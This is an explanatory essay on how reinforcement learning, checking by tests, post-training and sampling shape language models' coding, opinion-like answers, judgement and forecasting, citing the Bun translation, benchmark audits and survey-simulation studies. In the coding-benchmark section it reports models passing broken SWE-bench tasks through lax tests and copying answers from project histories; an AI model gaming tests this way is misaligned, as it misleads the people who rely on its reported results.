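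Models given further training did better than the originals on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before the further training than after it. During another training run, the success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its answers more varied did not close the gap.

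Yue and colleagues also found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model could solve nearly every problem that a trained model could. For two of these problems, the original model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, so it could plausibly have written them itself. They conclude that training makes existing reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning.

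Code is a good test of this claim because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, whereas faulty reasoning in mathematics can still produce the right number. One coding model, trained on 12,000 programming problems, showed the same pattern as the mathematics models on 279 problems from a later benchmark. However, the coding comparisons did not start from base models. One starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and another had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning through distillation. The results suggest that reinforcement learning added little to what the models had learned in earlier training, but they can't show that the ability came from pretraining.

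Distillation did extend what a model could do. A model trained on R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at the limit of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass-at-1 and pass-at-256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning came from the teacher and not from the reward alone.

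Yue and colleagues' standard of ability is also open to objection, because solving a problem once in 256 attempts shows very little skill. They acknowledge that even random tokens would include a solution given astronomically many attempts, though they used at most a few thousand. They also leave open whether much longer training would change the result. The coding model trained on 12,000 problems for only 832 steps.

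If a model writes correct code once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can make correct code its usual answer. The code in the training corpus therefore doesn't have to be mostly correct, as long as the model learns enough from it to succeed occasionally.

### Coding in 2026

A recent example is the translation of Bun, a program of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Up to 64 instances of the model then worked at once. For each piece of new code, two reviewing instances were given only the change and instructions to find faults. They caught some code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

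None of Claude's first complete draft worked. In further rounds, Claude fixed the compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks. After 11 days, the Rust version passed the suite on all platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing evidence that it contains the new version. The task also suited a language model unusually well, because the old program defined what the new one had to do and the tests already existed.

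The translation introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, but Rust removes a `debug_assert!` and any code inside it from release builds. The release build lost one necessary step this way, although the debug build worked.

Benchmarks give a less reliable picture of progress. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that engineers had already vetted. OpenAI audited 138 that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 still solved 31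 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it got the required name from its knowledge of Django's release history.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision classed 27.4% of the 731 problems as broken, and a panel of engineers classed 34.1% as broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% unsolvable. Even by OpenAI's lower figure, 72.6% of the problems were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

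Models can score well on a coding benchmark without solving its problems, either because lax tests accept incomplete solutions or because the models copy answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories. Similar faults in training problems would do more damage than a misleading score, because reinforcement learning would reward incomplete programs and penalise correct ones.

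The effect on finished software is smaller than the benchmarks might suggest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their use of AI tools. Commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with the addition of interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For interactive agents, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. App stores gained new apps, but total usage did not increase.

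Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would increase the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because the work mostly requires both. Part of the human work is presumably deciding what to build, and unit tests don't measure whether people will want the result.

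### Why checking matters most

Checks by compilers and tests explain the reliability of current models' code better than the predictability of code or the quality of published code. Claude's first Rust draft of Bun followed the language's patterns well enough to look plausible, but it became a working program only after the compiler and tests had exposed its faults. Training that rewards passing strict tests can explain why models improved so much at them, which a corpus full of errors like Django's can't. Yue and colleagues describe such training as the key driver of recent progress on complex logical tasks in mathematics and programming.

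Familiarity with the language still matters, because checking helps only if a model sometimes succeeds. In the esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 could read the interpreter's error messages and revise its program up to five times. Its score in Befunge-98 rose from 2.5% to 11.2%, but its score in Whitespace stayed at zero. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If it succeeds in one attempt in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%.

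Models are strong at code, but their training text explains less of this than is commonly argued. Working examples in that text made models able to write correct code occasionally, and training against tests made them do it regularly. If this explanation is right, a model won't be as reliable on a subject where text is plentiful but nobody can check its answers.

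## What "averaged internet opinion" means

On many practical questions nobody can check an answer, so training against tests can't correct what a model has learned from its corpus. Premise 4 of the common argument is that the model then gives a kind of average of what people wrote. "Average" could mean several things, and the meanings lead to different forecasts of how good the answers will be.

### Draws, modes and blends

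Suppose that 60% of the people who write about some dilemma recommend option A and 40% recommend option B. A model that has learned these proportions could answer in four ways:

- It can make a *random draw* from the writers' answers, which gives A six times out of ten.
- It can always give the *mode*, the most common answer, which is A.
- It can *blend* the opinions into one answer, by proposing a compromise or by reporting that opinion is divided.
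- It can make a *conditional draw* from the answers of people who resemble the apparent speaker. If the text so far reads like a lawyer's letter, and nine out of ten lawyers recommend B, it gives B nine times out of ten.

Temperature moves a model between the random draw and the mode. For the 60/40 split, it has these effects:

| Temperature | Answers A | Answers B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
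| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At any temperature, the model picks a single answer rather than a blend. If half the writers advise saving three months' expenses before leaving a job and half advise twelve, the average is seven and a half months. The model will output three or twelve, and almost never seven and a half, because nobody wrote that.

At temperature zero, a model may not give the most common answer, because it picks the most likely token at each step rather than the most likely whole answer. Suppose 36% of writers answer "Stay", 34% answer "Quit now" and 30% answer "Quit later". The most likely first token is "Quit", at 64%, and the most likely token after it is "now". The model therefore answers "Quit now", although "Stay" is the most common answer.

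### Answering as a particular speaker

A question always comes with some context, which affects whose writing is relevant to predicting the answer. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model has to infer what sort of person wrote the text so far to predict the rest. He imagines a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so average opinion doesn't help complete the sentence, and the model has to infer what else someone with this belief would believe.

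Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, a third believed another set, B, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by one author and gave no hint of the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles and then had it write its own. 31% of the network's articles fitted an author of type A, 33% fitted type B, and the other 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. If A and B had nothing in common and the network had ignored authorship, all ten statements would have come from A in only about one article in a thousand (½ to the power of 10). Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed the starting numbers at the average for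 type A, the network produced type A text 89% of the time.

The encyclopaedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the network learned to write articles that mostly didn't. Real models do this less consistently. Andreas had a version of GPT-3 complete a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate, and when Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the ball to land first. But the same model also contradicted itself within a story, writing about a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and whose mother always made it for her as a child.

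Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms. The chatbot's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character would. They stress that the model doesn't choose one character at the start. Many characters fit the opening lines, and each further line rules some of them out. They compare this to a game of Twenty Questions in which the model has "thought of" an object. If the player gives up and asks what it was, the model names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates the reply, it may name something else that fits equally well, so it had never picked an object. (They add that a model with private notes could write one down first, as a reasoning model now can.)

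This account is mainly about base models, which have no single opinion. A question written like a forum post tends to get a forum reply, while the same question in an interview with a careers adviser tends to get the kind of answer such advisers give interviewers. Neither reply is an average of the web. Post-training then makes one character, the assistant, the default, and this is the character the public mostly uses.

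### How concentrated the answers are

If finished models made random draws, their answers would vary roughly as much as people's do. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested this with questions that have many right answers, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh put 96 of these questions to 105 models, eight times each, at temperature 1. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers about trees, and *hammer* made up 95% of those about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were *serendipity*.

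For 20 categories, he could compare the models' answers with those of American students who had listed all the examples they could think of. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of students began with *oak* when listing trees. When listing fruits, 14% began with *orange*, which the models gave only 3 times in 828 answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the students made lists while the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow sample, drawn from American universities around 2004. A broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

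The models' favourite answer often differs from people's. Parikh had the students' full distribution of answers for 14 categories. With one vote per model, the models' top answer matched the students' in only five. Of the words the models gave, their favourite was the one most common in general writing in just 14 of the 96 categories. People write *potato* more often than *carrot*, yet 92% of the models' vegetable answers were *carrot* and half a percent were *potato*. These results rule out the crude idea that a model repeats whatever it has seen most. Models may still learn the writers' frequencies, because the relevant frequency is how often *carrot* follows a request for a vegetable, which a general word count doesn't measure.

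Asking models for something different changes the category they answer from more than it widens their range of answers. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models to name an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were *durian* or *rambutan*. The request limits the category to unusual fruits, and the models then give the most common answer within it.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and called it 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the proportions, it answered only B. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. Yet it correctly wrote out the 70/30 distribution when asked to do so in a single reply.

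Jang, Kim and Lee then turned to public opinion. They described imaginary Americans to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had it answer survey questions as each of them. For 57 of 100 pairs of a person and a question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts. This alone need not be a fault, since a real person would also tend to repeat an answer, but each description fits thousands of people who disagree with one another. The pooled answers are better evidence. The researchers measured error by *total variation distance*, the share of answers that one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Pooling the answers of 100 imaginary people gave an error of 0.46 against the real survey, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o once for the percentages.

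A finished model can therefore contain quite good information about how opinion divides and still answer as if everyone agreed. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two kinds of output in three open-weight models on questions from the World Values Survey. For 37% of questions, the answer a model gave the largest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. They also found that vague percentages can score well. Olmo 3.1 appeared to match the opinions of Mongolians better than those of nearly every other country, though its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. This happened because Mongolian opinion on these questions is spread almost evenly, and the model's estimates are fairly flat too.

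### Where the concentration comes from

Next-token prediction favours matching the writers' proportions, so it doesn't explain this concentration. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models before and after post-training, using 59 questions about the economy from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the *emulation* task, the model repeatedly played a respondent in an interview, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's categories. In the *estimation* task, the model stated the percentages directly. The table shows the total variation distance from the real survey, averaged over the general population and six groups such as Republicans and Protestants.

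| Model | Emulation error | Estimation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

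Post-training made all three models much worse at emulation and two of them better at estimation. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording, even at a temperature of 1.5. But by this measure, the base models matched the survey little better than giving every answer an equal share would. They scored better on a second measure, which treats "a little" as closer to "somewhat" than to "a great deal", so when they missed the exact category they tended to choose a nearby one. The survey dates from 2019, and the models also learned from later text.

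Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison attributes the concentration to post-training but can't identify which stage is responsible. Other experiments have tested models after each stage. In Parikh's census, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B gave the panel's favourite answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and then barely moved, ending at 57%. Some of the increase reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Fine-tuning also made models more likely to give an answer they often already favoured after pretraining. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the leading candidates directly, the base models ranked the panel's favourite first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance.

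Jang, Kim and Lee found a steadier rise in the older Olmo 2. They gave it target proportions such as 50/50 or 70/30, and its average error was 0.24 as a base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, did as well as its base model, while the version trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.54, compared with the base model's 0.20. In both lines of models, much of the change comes with supervised fine-tuning, and how much the later stages add depends on the model or on the test.

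*Typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar answers when comparing them, may explain the part that preference training plays. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports Zhang and colleagues' (2025) finding that raters favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. More data from the same raters won't remove the bias, because the new ratings will have it too.

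A short calculation shows how this sharpens a model's answers. Suppose an answer has probability p in the base model, and the raters' taste for the familiar adds α log p to its reward. Training usually also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best trade-off is then a probability proportional to

p^(1 + α/β)

This is the formula for temperature, with T = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, exactly as it would at a temperature of 0.5, but the change is now part of the model. In this simple case, a user could undo it by setting the temperature to 2. In practice, the effect can be too large to undo this way. Jang, Kim and Lee calculate that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to recover one of their 70/30 splits, but its interface allows at most 2.

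Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because concentration also appears without preference training. The Mistral model that Jang, Kim and Lee tested had only supervised fine-tuning, according to its developer's public description, and its error still rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can leave them more varied or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the data, and that it can move them towards the target from either side.

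Users can partly avoid this by asking for a list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may add little, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all the answers worked about as well as verbalized sampling or better.

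### Whose opinions appear

People who write online are not a representative sample of the public, and the people who rate answers for developers differ from both groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. This second group resembles OpenAI's published description of its raters, although the researchers had no data on the raters of these particular models. Every model matched some groups badly, including widowed people and those aged 65 and over, and OpenAI had reported having almost no raters of that age.

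The shift between income groups was small. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 with people who earned under $30,000 and 0.777 with those who earned over $100,000. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708. It was further from both groups than davinci, mainly because it usually put over 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no group of Democrats does. Santurkar and colleagues found that it came close to the majority view among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. These models are several generations old, so the political lean may have changed, but the recent experiments still find that models concentrate their probability on one option.

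Telling a model whom to speak for helps less than Andreas's encyclopaedia might suggest. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of real survey respondents. In the United States, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On questions from the World Values Survey, the models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than a simple table of what people with the same details usually say, and the larger models were no better.

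The newest models have the same problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol answered eight policy questions as 640 imaginary Koreans. On a question about work and family, all 640 took the side that 61% of real respondents had taken. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the model got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51. Five other models did no better overall. The researchers turned reasoning off and allowed no neutral answer, which may have worsened the results, but the original questionnaire gave similar ones.

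A label such as "woman, 60, university degree" carries little information about a person's opinions, and a post-trained model seems to fill the gap with a stereotype. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models showed differences between groups at about twice their real size, compared with about 70% for base models.

### When the majority is right

A model that gives the most common answer is in effect holding a vote among writers. This can be an excellent way to find the truth. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, considered voters who each choose between a right and a wrong answer. If n voters decide independently (with n odd) and each is right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

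Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

If 101 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each is right only 40% of the time. Voting magnifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong, so a model that gives the most common answer will be more accurate than most writers on some questions and less accurate on others.

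Independence matters as much as accuracy. Suppose the 101 voters copy their answers from three independent sources, about a third from each, and each source is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right whenever at least two of the sources are, which happens 65% of the time. Advice on the web contains plenty of such copying, and deduplication removes only the copies that share their wording.

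For the same reason, asking more models is a weak substitute for asking more people. Parikh remarks that someone who consults three assistants draws three samples from nearly the same distribution. Letting copies of a model argue doesn't help much either. Jang, Min and colleagues had groups of six GPT-6 Sol agents debate policy questions for three rounds. Many agents changed sides, but the groups reached nearly the same final positions even when each agent could see only its own contributions.

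### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether such a vote could make a model better than everyone it learned from. Their theory treats the trained model as an exact average of its teachers' probabilities. If the model draws at random from that average, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them, but a low temperature removes this limit.

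Suppose three chess players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and pick at random from ten legal moves in the rest. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other two each have a 10% chance of picking it, so its averaged probability is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%. Each wrong move gets under 7%. A model that learned these averaged probabilities from the players' games would find the best move 40% of the time if it sampled at a temperature of 1, and always if it chose the most likely move.

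Researchers trained small transformers on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, with no board and no rules. Three models were trained separately on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The researchers then rated each model by its games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500. At higher temperatures, their advantage over the players in their training data disappeared.

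Most of the gain came from a few positions. The lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder in different ways, so taking the most likely move filters out the blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of these stronger players, at least in the common positions they could measure, and suggest that the players' mistakes are too similar to cancel out. They describe a 1000-rated player as resembling a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, and say the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. They also say that any improvement over the training players comes from removing errors, and is not evidence that a model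 could find solutions beyond human experts.

The result shows that a model can be better than the people it learned from. How far this applies to advice depends on whether the same conditions hold. A chess move's quality doesn't depend on what players think of it, and beginners make different mistakes. On a question such as whether to leave a secure job, many writers may make the same mistake. They may give too much weight to a dramatic story they read recently, or know only the outcomes of people who chose to write about their experience. The most common answer would then be the shared mistake, while answers drawn at random would sometimes give the minority view.

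Zhang and colleagues' theory gives every teacher an equal vote, but they note that a model might also do better by giving some teachers more weight. One way to do this is to condition on the speaker. If a fifth of writers are experts and the rest share a misconception, a model that continues an expert's text can be right where the vote would be wrong. This requires some sign in the text that correlates with being right. For the capital of Australia, the style of a reference work is such a sign. Advice on leaving a job is harder because the text seldom shows how the advice turned out, even though a fluent and confident writer is easy to recognise.

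## Judgement and intuition where no answer can be checked

Someone giving advice about leaving a secure job can't know how the decision will turn out. Such questions call for *judgement*, which means choosing well when nobody can look up the answer as a fact, calculate it with a fixed procedure, or check it at the time. Moral judgement has a further difficulty, because people can agree on what will happen and still disagree about what someone ought to do.

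*Intuition* means reaching an answer at once, without conscious steps, whatever the question. Judgement can be intuitive, as when a doctor sees at a glance that a patient is in danger, or slow, as when a committee spends a month on a decision.

### When human intuition is reliable

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied confident professionals who were often wrong. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

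Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" accepts Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A chess master knows an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and seeing a familiar one brings a good move to mind. The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

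For intuition to be reliable, the environment must contain cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, but public information about a company doesn't show where its share price will go, because the price already reflects it. People can still develop skill where luck affects the outcome. Poker players, for example, can learn to recognise good bets even though they lose many of them.

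Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were expert at only some parts of their work.

Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician often felt that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he was usually right because he examined patients' tongues with unwashed hands and infected them himself.

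### What a text predictor gets of each condition

A language model gets far more practice in pretraining than any fire commander, and it gets immediate, unambiguous feedback after each token. But that feedback measures how well the model predicted the text. When a columnist tells a reader to resign, the loss is low if the model expected that advice, however resigning turned out for the reader. The model therefore has excellent conditions for learning what advisers say, but much poorer ones for learning whether their advice works.

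Some documents, such as accident reports, medical case histories and forum posts with an update a year later, record outcomes. A model can learn from these if the writers also recorded the cues that mattered.

Predicting a judge's decisions can even produce better judgement than the judge's own. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from the eleven scales of a personality test. For each clinician, the researcher fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's diagnoses from the scales. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the evidence as the clinicians did but more consistently. A language model could improve on the people it imitates in the same way, though it would also copy their consistent mistakes.

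Human judgement is also a lower standard than people tend to assume. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons of human judges with mechanical methods such as statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical methods did better in 63, the humans in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Most of these tasks had weak cues, which a formula can use consistently and a person can't. A model that gives mediocre advice on such a question may still be as good as the available experts.

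### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face, for instance, without being able to say how. If much of expertise is like this, that part is never written down, and a model that learns from text can't acquire it.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses on a ward for newborn babies who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found that they were using a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained on the literature of the time would have lacked some of these cues and might have got others backwards.

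But the nurses' knowledge could be written down, though it hadn't been yet. The researchers identified the cues and put them into a course for new nurses, and a later model could learn them from the course material.

Text can also contain patterns that no writer has stated. The chess models trained on Lichess games learned from lists of moves with no explanations. Ward notes could reveal early signs of infection in the same way, but only if the nurses wrote those signs down. A nurse who responds to a baby's colour without realising it may never record the colour.

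In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (2024), the sociologist of science Harry Collins objects that learning from the internet is not socialisation. Children first learn what to believe and how to behave from the people around them, whereas a model learns from text first and its developers correct it afterwards. Collins thinks this is why models state made-up claims as fluently as facts. He accepts that future systems might acquire an equivalent of a human upbringing if they become good enough at understanding speech and recognising objects.

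Collins identifies a real difference between people and models, but it isn't obvious which tasks depend on it. Post-training is a form of social correction, even if it comes late, and there may be another way to do some tasks that people do by judgement.

### Forecasting

Making a forecast takes judgement, and later events show how good the forecast was. One common scoring rule is surprisal applied to events instead of tokens, so the best policy is again to state the true odds.

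Models have recently become very good at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Entrants predicted, for example, the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest covered only four months.

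Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. It combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

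| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The gap in summer 2026 was too small to show which team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots, so adding more bots did not help.

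A third comparison, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), is between AI systems and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked higher on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like skill than questions about economic data, because they often concern novel, one-off events.

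However, the superforecasters last made predictions for this benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest here because its business is human superforecasting, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new human round. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem because people and bots forecast in the same season.

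### How forecasting systems work

Most of these systems use an ordinary language model inside a *scaffold*, a program that guides the model through a long research process. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

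Metaculus publishes the simpler instructions it gives its own bots. Each bot receives the question, background information and a summary of recent news. Before answering, it has to state how much time remains, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. Metaculus also reminds it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. With this method, Metaculus's bots came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

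This suggests that better scaffolds now matter, and Metaculus found the same in a survey of bot makers. But an elaborate system isn't always necessary. Jeffrey Liang says he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the bot that won the Metaculus Cup. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Developers can also give forecasting systems the feedback that advice usually lacks. They can show a system only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, compare it with the outcome, and try again with different instructions. Hindustan Times points out that a human forecaster can't forget the outcome and start again.

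Outcomes can also be used to train the model itself. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses reinforcement learning because correct examples of forecasting are hard to obtain from people. An outcome is a much weaker training signal than a unit test. A well-calibrated forecast of 80% will look wrong one time in five, and it takes close to a hundred resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists noisy, sparse outcomes among the main difficulties.

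Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) replies to the argument from unwritten knowledge. Its author, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, still thinks models lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living, but he now thinks this matters less for forecasting than he once did. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

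This success may not extend to decisions. Someone thinking of leaving a job needs to know what will happen if they leave and what will happen if they stay. Only one of these conditions will occur, so nobody can check both halves of the forecast. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs were significantly worse at conditional questions of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2026, reports that the experts it consulted believed AIs had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

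### Choosing what to research

Research requires judgement about which question to pursue, what evidence would settle it and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One was about the characters that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in a model's data. The agents received each paper's central question without the answer, and the original authors graded the results.

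The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing power for experiments. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with only one engineering problem, a bug in the software that ran them. On the conference's six-point scale, the authors gave one paper a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject).

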